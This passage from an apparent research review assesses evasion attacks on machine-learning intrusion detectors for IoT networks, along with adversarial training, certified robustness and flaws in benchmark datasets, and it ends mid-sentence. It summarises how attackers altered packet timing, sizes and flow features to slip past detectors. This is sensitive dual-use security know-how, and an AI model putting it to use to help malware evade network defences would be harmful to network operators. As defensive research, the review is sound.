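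Whether the results hold for intrusion detection depends on the requirement that altered traffic still does its job. PANTS represents this requirement with limits such as the 20% cap on delay, which make sense for a video call. A network scan or a password-guessing attack can tolerate far more delay, so these limits may be too strict for the attackers that an intrusion detector faces. Jin and Apostolaki did not send altered traffic over a network to see whether it still worked.

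### Replaying altered attacks

Han and colleagues had already tested packet-level changes on attack traffic in 2020. Their attacker can change the gaps between the original packets and insert extra packets that the victim ignores, but never deletes or reorders the originals. In the main tests, the attacker could add up to half as many packets as there were originally, and the attack could take up to five times as long. The attacker gets no feedback from the detector and may or may not know which features the detector uses.

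The main target was Kitsune, a detector that learns what benign traffic looks like and flags packets that deviate from it. Six sets of attack traffic came from two public collections, one recorded in a video surveillance network. Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in simulated networks and compared the effects. The evasion rates in the table cover only the malicious traffic that Kitsune had caught before it was altered.

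| Attack traffic | Evasion, features known | Evasion, features unknown | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet scan | 99.4% | 83.5% | Same 8 devices found; 2.4 s instead of 0.8 s |
| Fuzzing (malformed input) | 98.7% | 82.7% | Same number of malformed packets; 2.9 s instead of 3.8 s |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 53.2% | Bandwidth down 39% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | Same 3 open ports found; 26.9 s instead of 6.6 s |
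| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | Same 60 attempts; 11.3 s instead of 2.8 s |
| DDoS flood | 55.9% | 33.1% | 68 Mbps instead of 107 Mbps |

Han and colleagues conclude that the attacks kept their effect in every case. The replay supports this directly for the two scans, which found the same devices and ports as before. For password guessing, they could only count the attempts because they didn't know the real password. For the fuzzing and the two floods, they had no information about the targets and couldn't reproduce the damage. A flood that loses more than a third of its bandwidth may no longer overwhelm its victim, so some of the changes that evaded detection in those rows may also have made the attack fail.

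The main drawback of altering the other attacks was that they took longer, which matters little because a port scan that takes 27 seconds instead of 7 is still quick. The 20% limit on delay in PANTS would have ruled out the altered versions of both scans and of the password guessing.

Detectors that use flow statistics did somewhat better than packet-level ones. Across six types of model using flow features, 31% to 85% of the previously detected botnet traffic evaded detection after it was altered, as did 26% to 50% of the DDoS traffic. With Kitsune's packet-level features, the ranges were 34% to 99% for botnet traffic and 18% to 80% for DDoS traffic. But the support vector machine was twice as easy to evade on botnet traffic when it used flow features.

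### Retraining failed on altered attacks

Han and colleagues tried three defences on Kitsune, including adversarial training. They retrained the detector on 80% of the adversarial feature vectors their attack had produced, with the correct labels. They describe the effect as very limited and unstable.

The feature vectors used for retraining were targets for the attack and did not have to correspond to any traffic. The attacker first finds a record that the detector would accept, then searches for packets whose features come as close to it as possible. Retraining on the targets therefore protects against records that the altered traffic may never match. Han and colleagues write that retraining can hinder the search for targets but cannot stop the attacker from exploiting weak features when altering the packets.

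This is close to what Jin and Apostolaki found when they augmented their data with PGD examples. Both experiments have the weakness of using batches of examples that need not correspond to any traffic, although Han and colleagues generated theirs with a neural network instead of PGD. Kitsune is also poorly suited to this defence because it learns only from benign traffic, so examples labelled as attacks have no obvious place in its training. We can infer little from the result about a supervised detector that trains on PGD examples at every update.

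Their own proposal, adversarial feature reduction, removes the features that attackers can exploit most easily:

1. Simulate the packet-level attack on the detector.
2. Score each feature by how close the altered traffic came to the attacker's target, with a penalty when the traffic evaded detection.
3. Delete the 20% of features with the worst scores and train the detector on the rest.

It cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose or fell by less than five percentage points. Conventional feature selection, which also kept 80% of the features but chose them for their value in detection, helped only in some cases.

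Feature reduction removes a weak feature, while adversarial training can only make the detector rely on it less. But the feature scores come from one simulated attack, which is also used to test the defence. Another attacker might exploit features that scored well, and a deleted feature may have been the best sign of an attack missing from the six traffic sets.

### Guarantees instead of tests

Certified robustness methods prove that no change within a stated region can alter the classifier's answer, rather than searching for evasions. The main technique for traffic classifiers is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the input cannot alter the result.

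In the standard version with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the guarantee covers any change with an L2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that received the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When p is 0.99, this limit is about 2.33σ.

The worked flow shows why randomized smoothing is hard to use on traffic. Padding two packets to 1,185 bytes moves the scaled record by about 0.152, so a guarantee against it would need σ of about 0.065, even if the detector gave 99% of the noisy copies the same label. For the packet count, that is noise with a standard deviation of 65 packets, in a flow of ten. Most of the noisy copies would describe other kinds of traffic or traffic that could not exist, and the detector would lose much of its ability to recognise small flows.

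*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem by fitting the noise to each feature, so the protected region can be wide for some features and narrow for others. In tests on Kitsune and two other traffic analysis systems, it produced larger guaranteed regions than earlier methods. The system still has to classify many noisy copies of each flow, but it can do so in parallel, and the delay was 99% shorter on average than for methods that compute an exact guarantee.

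BARS certifies robustness to changes in features. Jin and Apostolaki object that one extra packet can move a record outside the certified region, and that an operator cannot translate the region into limits on an attacker. They also note that certified robustness is generally lower than the robustness adversarial training achieves in tests.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, answer the first objection by using noise that resembles attackers' changes to traffic. The noise pads and delays packets and also accounts for inserted ones, so the guarantee directly covers combinations of these changes. On six traffic analysis models and two datasets, they report much stronger guarantees against three packet-level attacks than BARS and two other methods gave, with "very minimal" loss of performance on unaltered traffic.

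Yan and colleagues combine the certified classifier with an anomaly detector to handle attackers who pad beyond the guaranteed region. Changes small enough to look normal tend to fall within the guarantee, while larger ones make the flow look unusual. The researchers report that the combination kept a high defence rate as the attacks became stronger. Computation may be the larger obstacle for IoT networks, because smoothing multiplies the work a gateway does for every flow, and the experiments ran on a server with three graphics processors.

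## Constraint-respecting and packet-level tests on IoT data

Jin and Apostolaki's packet-level tests used VPN, app and video-call traffic, so they provide little evidence about detectors that monitor cameras and smart plugs. Several studies have attacked detectors of IoT traffic with changes more realistic than unconstrained FGSM perturbations. They measure how much these changes degrade detection on IoT data and how much a detector gains from training on them, but none trains a detector on FGSM or PGD examples and then attacks it with altered packets that still function.

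### Random changes within each attack's usual range

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduces A2PM, an attack that needs no gradient. For each type of malicious traffic, A2PM records the range of every numerical feature and the combinations of categories that occur together. For up to 50 rounds, it changes numerical features by a random 10% to 30% of their range and replaces category combinations with other recorded ones. It keeps port, protocol and service fixed and does not change benign flows.

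They tested the attack on about a million flows from IoT-23, a collection of recordings of malware on IoT devices. The detectors were a random forest and a small neural network, each with and without adversarial retraining on one altered copy of every malicious flow. The same method generated these copies and the test attack. Accuracy in these tests covers only malicious flows.

When A2PM altered attack flows to get them classified as benign, the undefended neural network's accuracy fell below 50% at round 43, while the undefended forest's accuracy settled at about 86%. Retraining kept the forest above 99%. The retrained neural network also did better than the original, although many altered flows still evaded it. Retraining helped little only when any wrong label counted as a successful attack, including one attack mistaken for another, which matters less to an operator.

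The forest's 99% accuracy may not reflect how well it detects rarer attacks, because port scans make up 96% of the malicious flows. Command-and-control flows, which a botnet operator uses to instruct infected devices, make up only 1.2%. If all the forest's errors fell on these flows, it would miss about four-fifths of them.

The altered records are also less realistic than Vitorino and colleagues suggest. Their published example from an office network is a Slowloris flow, an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. The original flow lasts 109 seconds, and its average gap of 13.6 seconds between packets and its rate of 0.0825 packets per second both imply nine packets. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds, but its average gap of 19.4 seconds implies about seven packets while its rate of 0.0429 per second implies about five, which is impossible for a single flow. A2PM changes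 each numerical feature separately, on IoT-23 as well, so it keeps values within valid ranges and categories but can make related features contradict each other.

### Tree ensembles on two IoT datasets

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, repeated the experiment with random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and Isolation Forest, an outlier detector that doesn't use labels. They used the same IoT-23 captures and part of Bot-IoT, and gave A2PM up to 30 attempts per flow. They again retrained each model on one A2PM-perturbed copy of every malicious flow.

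The damage was worse on Bot-IoT. When models only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, LightGBM's accuracy on malicious flows fell to 26.04%, while the lowest score on IoT-23 was XGBoost's 68.35%. Retraining raised random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM above 97% on Bot-IoT, but not Isolation Forest, which had scored below 85% even on unaltered flows.

In another set of tests, the detectors also had to name the type of attack, and some of the apparent damage came from confusing one attack with another. On Bot-IoT, random forest and XGBoost fell to about 65% when any wrong label counted as an error. When A2PM aimed only for the label "benign", they scored 87.50% and 97.14%, respectively. After retraining, the random forest matched its 99.98% score on unaltered flows.

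These figures don't show how retraining affected performance on benign traffic. Vitorino and colleagues again calculated accuracy on malicious flows only and report no false positive rates, so the retrained models could be over-flagging benign flows, as in TabularBench, without lowering these scores. They tuned the models on a version of F1 that weights the benign class equally with every other class, which makes a complete collapse on benign traffic unlikely. But retraining doubled the number of malicious flows in the training data, which could make a detector raise more alarms. Bot-IoT could hardly settle the question, because its test set contains only about 143 benign flows.

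The same doubt applies to the Isolation Forest on IoT-23. It caught 99.98% of malicious flows before and during the attack, but a detector that flagged nearly every flow would score about as well.

### An attacker who never queries the detector

A2PM checks the detector's output after each round, which a botnet operator can seldom do. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues removed that advantage in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026). They split samples of ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT in half and trained the defender's detectors on one half. The attacker trained surrogate models on the other half and used them to create the altered flows.

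Their attack changes only a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent, and keeps dependent features such as packet rate consistent. It moves the three features step by step towards the average benign flow until the surrogate labels the flow benign. All four of the defender's detectors had precision and recall above 90% on unaltered traffic. The table gives their average detection rates across the attacker's surrogates.

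| Detector | Under attack | Under attack, with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

Detection of some attacks fell sharply. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Every model's detection rate for backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10%.

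The changes were small. For denial of service, the attack usually changed only the duration, often by less than a second. An infected camera could easily delay its packets by that much without triggering a 15-second idle timeout, which would split the record in two.

Debicha and colleagues edited flow records and did not replay any traffic, so it is less certain that the delayed attack would still work. A flow that sends its packets over 1.1 seconds instead of 0.1 has one-eleventh the packet rate, which could weaken a flood. The attacker's data also came from the same testbed as the defender's, so the surrogate models probably resembled the target more closely than a real attacker's would.

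Debicha and colleagues placed a filter in front of the detector instead of testing adversarial training, which they criticise for needing a lot of computation and for lowering accuracy on benign traffic. The filter consists of 13 small classifiers, one per feature, trained on unaltered flows and on examples from the same attack. The table shows results for the better of two rules for combining their outputs. With the other rule, the decision tree's detection rate against flows made using a random forest surrogate fell from 50% to 39%.

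With the filter, each decision takes about 2.3 times as long. Debicha and colleagues argue that the filter preserves performance on ordinary traffic because the detector does not change. However, a filter can reject benign flows, and they report no false positive rate for it.

### Trees and neural networks under valid perturbations

On IoT-23, the undefended random forest withstood A2PM much better than the neural network did, and Vitorino and colleagues suggest that tree-based models may be inherently more robust on IoT traffic. But on their office network data, one round of A2PM lowered the forest's accuracy by about 33 percentage points and the neural network's by only about 15.

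Other experiments also count against a general advantage for trees. LightGBM fell to 26.04% on Bot-IoT, and the attack by Debicha and colleagues roughly halved the detection rates of a decision tree and a random forest. Grini and colleagues tested seven classifiers on examples that had passed their validity filter. On their severity measure, which they do not define, the C&W attack scored 31.39 against a random forest and 1.92 against a convolutional network. Their data contained no IoT traffic. The examples also came from a surrogate neural network, so the gap may not hold for attacks aimed directly at each model.

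The features may explain why the forest did well on IoT-23. Only 8 of the 42 are numerical, and A2PM could not change the port, protocol or service. If the forest relied on those fixed features, its predictions would be hard to change.

On both networks, retraining helped the forest more, and the design of A2PM is a likely reason. The attack keeps each numerical feature within the range that its class shows in the data. A decision tree splits records at thresholds, so it can easily learn such a range from a few altered copies. This would explain how one copy per flow protected the forest against 50 rounds of attack. This retraining would not protect against an attacker who pads packets beyond the sizes in the recordings, a case that neither A2PM study covers.

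### PGD training with and without traffic rules

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, ran the most direct comparison of unconstrained and constrained adversarial training on IoT flows. Their classifier separates malicious traffic from several kinds of ordinary device traffic. They trained one version with unconstrained PGD and another with PGD limited to valid packet sizes, headers and timing, then tested both against the constrained attack. The second version had therefore trained on the same attack used in the test, except that the attack ran for five steps in training and ten in testing.

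The article contains two conflicting sets of results for ε = 0.10, the largest budget:

| Training | Clean accuracy, set A | Robust accuracy, set A | Clean accuracy, set B | Robust accuracy, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 29.4% | 95.3% | 75.1% |
| PGD without rules | 93.8% | 52.1% | 93.8% | 84.3% |
| PGD with rules | 94.2% | 70.6% | 97.4% | 90.6% |

The abstract gives both 70.6% and 90.6% without explaining the difference. The second set of results probably comes from a weaker attack, different data or different models. A misprint cannot explain the difference, because the scores for the ordinary and PGD-trained models also differ between the sets. Li and Zhang's full method also rejects flows unlike normal device traffic, which could raise their own model's score in one set but would not lift ordinary PGD training from 52.1% to 84.3%.

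The 70.6% figure is safer to rely on because it comes from results that Li and Zhang explicitly describe as untargeted attacks at increasing budgets, and their conclusion repeats it as about 70%. Even if both sets of results describe the same model, the lower score would be the better guide.

The three methods rank in the same order in both sets. PGD training without the rules recovered some accuracy against rule-abiding PGD, and training with the rules recovered more. The difference was 18.5 points in set A and 6.3 in set B, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The partial recovery without the rules is some evidence that robustness from unconstrained PGD examples carries over to constrained changes on IoT flows, though less completely than in the botnet experiment, where PGD training stopped every FENCE example.

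Adversarial training also helped against the attack that matters most to an operator, which disguises malicious flows as benign. That attack succeeded 67.9% of the time against the undefended model, 41.6% after PGD training without rules, and 14.3% after training with them.

The false alarm figures come from the less reliable set B. Ordinary PGD training raised the false positive rate from 5.2% to 6.1%, while Li and Zhang's method lowered it to 3.1%. Their rejection step alone removed 3.8% of benign flows, so the 3.1% probably excludes them.

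The study is weak evidence. Li and Zhang say they mainly used CICIoT2023, which they describe as millions of flows in 10 to 15 classes, but their data table lists 85,000 samples in five classes, such as "Smart-Light Control". They describe the traffic rules only in general terms. The perturbation budget for continuous features is a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than a sender could change them by padding packets. Every attack also edits the feature vector rather than the packets.

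### Altered packets in IoT networks

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) recorded packet data from a smart home with cameras, a smart plug, a lamp and other commercial devices for an early IoT experiment, *Hardening machine learning denial of service (DoS) defences against adversarial attacks*. They considered FGSM unsuitable for packets and instead wrote rules for altering denial-of-service packets. The altered samples lowered the classifiers' performance by up to 47.2 percentage points, and retraining on some of these samples raised it again.

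Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, went further and altered recorded traffic. Their attack uses a neural network to adjust the timing, payload size and protocol of malicious packets, then recalculates the detector's features from the altered packets. They tested nine deep-learning detectors on traffic from CICIoT2023, which covers 105 devices, and on the Kitsune data, which come from a network of surveillance cameras and a Wi-Fi network with nine IoT devices and three PCs (*Kitsune*, 2018).

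When the attacker knew all the detector's features, the attack cut detection by more than half on four of the six sets of attack traffic, with the largest drop, over 99%, on fuzzing traffic. Detection fell less on backdoor traffic, from 91% to 46%. On further data from ToN-IoT, the attack reduced the detection rate of the detector that combines convolutional and recurrent layers from 99.12% to 12.48% on scanning traffic and from 96.19% to 26.78% on ransomware. An attacker who knew none of the detector's features could still cut detection by about 30%.

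Yao and colleagues replayed original and altered traffic in Docker containers and concluded that the attacks basically kept their function. In their example, a fuzzing attack kept its packet sizes after alteration and took 22.56 seconds instead of 23.95. This shows that the altered packets can cross a network, but not that they still do harm. The alterations can also switch packets between TCP and UDP, and a service that expects TCP would ignore a UDP packet. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the ransomware's evasion to such switches, so some flows that escaped detection may no longer have been working attacks.

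As a defence, they retrained detectors on benign traffic and the features of their own altered packets. This reduced the attack's evasion rate by 42% on botnet traffic and by 54% on distributed denial of service traffic, the best result they reported. They do not make clear whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points. From a starting evasion rate of 80%, for example, the botnet reduction would leave 46% if relative and 38% if in points, so many attacks would get through either way.

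Han and colleagues had gained much less from retraining the Kitsune detector on target vectors that did not have to match any traffic. Yao and colleagues may have done better because they used features computed from altered packets. They also tried keeping only the 70% of features most important for detection, but this gave limited, unstable protection.

Retraining also cut FGSM's evasion rate on botnet traffic by 51%. Robustness carried over from packet-level training to a feature-space attack, but an operator would need the reverse. This result doesn't imply that FGSM training would stop altered packets.

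Valid packets can also cause false alarms. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* studies intrusion detectors for MQTT, a lightweight protocol that sensors use to publish readings. The detectors classified ordinary MQTT messages as benign with near-perfect confidence, far from the decision boundary, which usually suggests robustness to small perturbations. Yet when an infected sensor sent harmless messages with a specially written topic and payload, the detectors raised an alarm 80.19% to 100% of the time. The attack did not use gradients. In simulations of a security team's workload, the false alarms delayed the investigation of real ones by up to two hours a day. Retraining on the attack's packets corrected these errors but reduced recall on real attacks, as described earlier.

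### What each IoT detector trained on

| Study | Data | Examples used for hardening | Test attack | Packets altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurung and colleagues | NF-ToN-IoT-v2 | FGSM | FGSM | no |
| Vitorino and colleagues, 2022 | IoT-23 | A2PM, one round | A2PM, up to 50 rounds | no |
| Vitorino and colleagues, 2023 | IoT-23, Bot-IoT | A2PM, one round | A2PM, up to 30 attempts | no |
| Debicha and colleagues | ToN-IoT, Bot-IoT | the test attack, for a separate filter | changes to three features | no |
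| Li and Zhang | CICIoT2023, by their description | PGD, with and without rules | PGD with rules | no |
| Anthi and colleagues | smart-home testbed | the test attack | rule-based changes to packet features | features only |
| Yao and colleagues | Kitsune, CICIoT2023, ToN-IoT | the test attack | altered traffic; FGSM | yes |
| *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* | Edge-IIoTset | the test attack | altered benign messages | yes |

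No row in the table combines FGSM or PGD training with a packet-level attack. Most of the detectors were trained on examples from the same method later used to attack them, so their gains are best read as upper limits, like those in the same-attack tests on FGSM. Raj and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD on another IoT dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, but they did not test any defence, and they acknowledge that their perturbations would produce broken packets.

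Jin and Apostolaki attacked PGD-trained models with changes that a sender could make, but they tested traffic classifiers outside IoT. Yao and colleagues generate both FGSM examples and altered packets for the same detector, so they already have most of what the missing experiment needs. They could train the detector on the FGSM examples, test it on the altered packets, check that each replayed attack still harms its target, and count the false alarms on unaltered device traffic.

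## From a labelled testbed capture to a live IoT network

Nearly all the IoT results so far come from public datasets, most of which were recorded in laboratories. Researchers connect real or simulated devices, launch attacks from machines they control, record the packets and label the flows afterwards. A detector that scores well on such a recording may have learned how malware behaves, or only patterns specific to that laboratory.

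### How researchers captured the traffic

A team at UNSW Canberra built the Bot-IoT dataset using virtual machines running scripts that imitated devices such as a smart fridge and a thermostat. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018), which introduced the dataset, rates both its testbed and its traffic as realistic. But almost none of the flows are benign, whereas a detector on a live network would see mostly benign traffic.

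The same university released ToN-IoT in 2020. According to *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023), all attack flows in the dataset come from 19 addresses.

For IoT-23, researchers at the Czech Technical University ran malware on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, in 20 of the 23 recordings. The other three contain only benign traffic, from a smart lamp, a voice assistant and a door lock. A classifier trained on these recordings could therefore learn partly to identify the device instead of the malware.

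CICIoT2023, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is closer to a real building full of IoT devices. Its 33 attacks come from compromised IoT devices, but the researchers still chose the attack tools, targets and schedule.

Benign traffic deserves as much attention as the attacks, because false alarms come from it. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) cites work by Layeghy and colleagues, who found significant statistical differences between the benign traffic in three synthetic datasets, including ToN-IoT, and the benign traffic in two captures from real networks.

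### Wrong labels, near-copies and giveaway features

Dataset builders often label flows by address and time, so everything an attacking machine sends during an attack counts as malicious, including its routine background traffic. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) audited seven datasets, including ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. They grouped similar flows within more than 65 attack classes and examined the original packets for example flows.

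Researchers found that ordinary DNS lookups, which translate website names into addresses, made up 55% of the functioning flows labelled "denial of service" in ToN-IoT. Among flows labelled "cross-site scripting", an attack that plants code in web pages, the share was 28%. The labels also don't show that some attacks failed. For example, ToN-IoT's backdoor class and Bot-IoT's theft class include attacks on closed ports, where the target had no service to attack.

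Raskovalov, Gabdullin and Dolmatov (2022), in *Investigation and rectification of NIDS datasets and standardized feature set derivation*, cleaned the original ToN-IoT. They filtered out irrelevant traffic, such as flows leaving the test network, and corrected labels on normal exchanges with the router. The dataset shrank from 21,978,630 flows to 18,902,360. The cross-site scripting class lost 57% of its flows, and the man-in-the-middle class lost all 1,052 of its flows.

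This may partly explain why Gurung and colleagues' XGBoost detector recognised only 30% of man-in-the-middle flows in NF-ToN-IoT-v2, which comes from the same packet captures. Raskovalov and colleagues did not clean that version, but if its labels have the same fault, the detector classified some of the flows counted as errors correctly.

The exporter also changes the dataset. The number of backdoor flows falls from 508,116 in the original ToN-IoT to 16,809 in NF-ToN-IoT-v2, and the benign share rises from 3.6% to 36%. In an earlier NetFlow version of the dataset, Raskovalov and colleagues found duplicated flows with different attack labels.

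Near-identical flows are a bigger problem for tests of adversarial training. Flood and colleagues sorted each attack class into clusters and compared random pairs of flows within them. In the most repetitive cluster of each ToN-IoT class, 85% to 100% of pairs were almost the same. A random split puts near-copies of one flow into both the training and the test data. FGSM against a fixed model then alters those copies similarly, so a retrained detector can classify the altered test flows by memorising their near-copies in the training data. This could account for part of the 94.5% accuracy that Gurung and colleagues report on FGSM examples.

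The audit also measured how well a single feature can identify an attack. A random forest with only one feature reached an F1 score of at least 0.97 on seven of ToN-IoT's nine attack classes, and at least 0.98 on all four in Bot-IoT. Flood and colleagues saw little connection between such features and how the attacks work. Addresses identify attacks even more directly, but a classifier that memorises 19 attacking addresses will miss the same malware at a twentieth address.

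A feature that gives away the label can make a detector look more or less robust than it is. If the attacker may change that feature, evasion is trivial. Heydari and Nyarko used UNSW-NB15 for their PGD-trained networks, as did Nasir and colleagues. In that dataset, protocol and time-to-live (the limit on how many routers a packet may cross) are enough to separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues fooled every model they tried by giving attack flows the values typical of benign traffic, without using gradients. The constrained JSMA attack by Sheatsley and colleagues always fooled the network whose gradients it used, but succeeded only 79% of the time on other neural networks and 17% on decision trees.

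If the attack is not allowed to change the feature that reveals the label, the detector looks robust. A random forest that relies on the destination port will withstand any attack that cannot change the port, whether or not the forest has learned anything about malware.

In newer datasets, the recording session can reveal a flow's label. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists the contents of CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, which has 3.6 million flows. Attacks make up 62% of the flows in its denial-of-service sessions and 86% in its ARP-spoofing sessions, where the attacker redirects a local network's traffic, but only 0.15% in its DNS-beaconing sessions. A rule that flagged every flow from the denial-of-service and ARP-spoofing sessions would catch 88% of the attacks in the dataset, but would also flag 13% of benign flows. A classifier could learn that rule from any feature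 that reveals the session, such as a timestamp.

### Traffic changes without an attacker

On a live network, owners add new devices, vendors update firmware and cloud services move to other servers. These changes alter flow records even when there is no attack. Researchers call a difference between training data and later data "distribution shift", or "concept drift" when it develops over time.

Adversarial training doesn't address this problem, because it makes a detector's classifications stable only near the records it trained on. Suppose an update switches a camera from sending status messages averaging 100 bytes to sending image fragments averaging 1,200 bytes. With the feature ranges of the worked flow, the camera's mean packet size changes by 0.73 on the scaled range, almost 15 times an ε of 0.05. If the detector wrongly flags this new traffic, a more robust detector will also flag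 small variations of it.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, then tested them unchanged on two other datasets to measure the effect of moving to a new network. The two datasets were Gotham 2025, which covers 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. The table gives the range over the four models, with each new dataset's natural share of attacks.

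| Test data | Share of attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset, same network | not stated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gotham 2025 | 10.6% | 0.11–0.18 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.18–0.28 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.05–0.07 | 0.67–0.98 | 0.09–0.13 |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the decision tree had a recall of 0.98 but a precision of 0.07, which is about the same as the share of attacks in the data. Together, these figures imply that it flagged around 99% of benign flows.

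Part of the collapse comes from the experiment's design. The three datasets had so little in common that Hakim and colleagues could use only 16 features, and they had to fill in zeros for the TCP flags missing from WUSTL-IIoT-2021. A richer set of features might transfer better.

They had also replaced port numbers with four broad categories to keep the models from memorising ports, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack flows in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

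Hakim and colleagues also attacked each model with HopSkipJump and concluded that robustness was unrelated to performance on a new network. The two neural networks that did best on Gotham were the easiest to fool, with accuracy falling to 6%. The test used only four models and 100 flows, which is weak evidence for a general rule. They also don't report a limit on how much the attack could change a flow. None of the models had adversarial training.

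Other researchers have found similar losses. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, tested three sets of flow features across four IoT datasets and found that models performed significantly worse on new datasets. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares XGBoost with a fine-tuned language model on two NetFlow datasets. The two models were statistically tied on the network they were trained on. On the other network, XGBoost's F1 score was 15 points higher than the language model's, and the language model's false positive rate reached 78%.

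Only one of these cross-network studies includes an adversarially trained detector, and its evidence is weak. Mukhef, Ali and Ibrahim (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, used four NetFlow datasets, including versions of ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. Macro-F1, the average F1 score over all classes, was between 0.982 and 0.990 on the training network and between 0.875 and 0.922 on the others. Their table doesn't identify which model produced these scores, but they write that every model, which would include the adversarially trained one, dropped substantially. They also planned to attack the detectors on the unfamiliar networks, which would have tested them against both attacks and a change of network, but they published no results from this.

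Training on some data from the new network can help. With 14,805 labelled flows from Gotham, the F1 score of Hakim and colleagues' decision tree rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 flows but dropped to 0.43 with more, and another never improved. But someone would have to label those flows, including real attacks, for each new network.

### What a false positive rate costs

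In the earlier example, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks in a million flows. If an IoT network produces this traffic every day, the detector's precision depends only on its false positive rate on the 999,000 benign flows.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 4% | 39,960 | 2.3% |
| 34% | 339,660 | 0.3% |
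| 78% | 779,220 | 0.1% |

The false-positive rates of 2% and 4% come from the benign recall in Gurung and colleagues' two sets of results, although the 4% probably describes benign flows that FGSM had altered. The 34% follows from the precision and recall of Hakim and colleagues' best model on Gotham, and the 78% is the language model's rate on an unfamiliar network. Neither detector would catch 95% of attacks in those settings, so the precision in those two rows is too high.

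At a false-positive rate of 2%, an analyst would receive about 14 false alarms a minute. Even at 0.1%, about half of all alarms would be false.

The same calculation can compare the benefit of robustness with the extra false alarms. Suppose an attacker disguises 100 of the 1,000 malicious flows, the original detector misses them all, and an adversarially trained one catches 95. If the training also raises the false positive rate from 2% to 4%, the operator gets 95 more detections and 19,980 more false alarms a day, or about 210 false alarms per extra detection. If nobody attempts evasion, the operator gets the extra false alarms without the extra detections.

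A detector can do well on a balanced test set and still have low precision when attacks are rarer. On a sample of WUSTL-IIoT-2021 with a much higher share of attacks, the decision tree's precision was 0.36 instead of 0.07, with the same recall.

### What an outside attacker can know and do

How often attackers would try such a disguise depends on what they can learn about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls a device inside the network, such as an infected camera, and wants to stay unnoticed. They judge how realistic it is for the attacker to have each of five powers.

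| Power | How an attacker could get it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | Break into the operator's or the vendor's storage | Unlikely |
| Knowledge of the trained model | Gain administrator rights on the detector | Unlikely |
| Knowledge of the features | Guess from common practice | Partial knowledge is realistic |
| Feedback from the detector | Watch how the defenders react, or buy the same product | Difficult and limited |
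| Altering the input | Change the device's own traffic | Realistic for packets, but not for flow records |

Feedback is the least clear-cut of the five. Every test flow risks raising an alert, so a careful attacker would spread a few queries over days or weeks. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways an attacker could see the verdicts: breaking into the detector's console, noticing which connections an automatic defence blocks, or buying the same commercial product and experimenting on it privately. They consider the last option feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers.

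The argument that attackers cannot get feedback from a detector fits a company with a security team better than a home. When a consumer gateway blocks suspicious connections, malware on an infected camera can infer which of its flows the detector flagged. An attacker can also buy such a gateway cheaply, and one purchase could help against every household that owns the same model, although the attacker would still have to reproduce the victim's traffic and settings.

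### The dispute over practicality

Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University make the strongest case that the threat is impractical in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026). They list the steps an attacker must complete to evade detection. Even an attacker who alters packets must know or guess the detector's features, control the side effects of the changes, and keep the attack working.

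To meet the last requirement, an attacker must know something about the target. Vitorino and colleagues illustrate this with Slowloris, which works only while its connections stay open. Their server closes any connection after 30 seconds without a packet. An attacker who spaces packets 22 to 28 seconds apart keeps the attack alive, while gaps of 18 to 32 seconds break it. Both versions might fool a detector. In this case, the attacker can find the limit by testing the web server, without querying the detector.

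In the 2026 revision, elShehaby and Matrawy identify three routes that might work in practice, each with a drawback:

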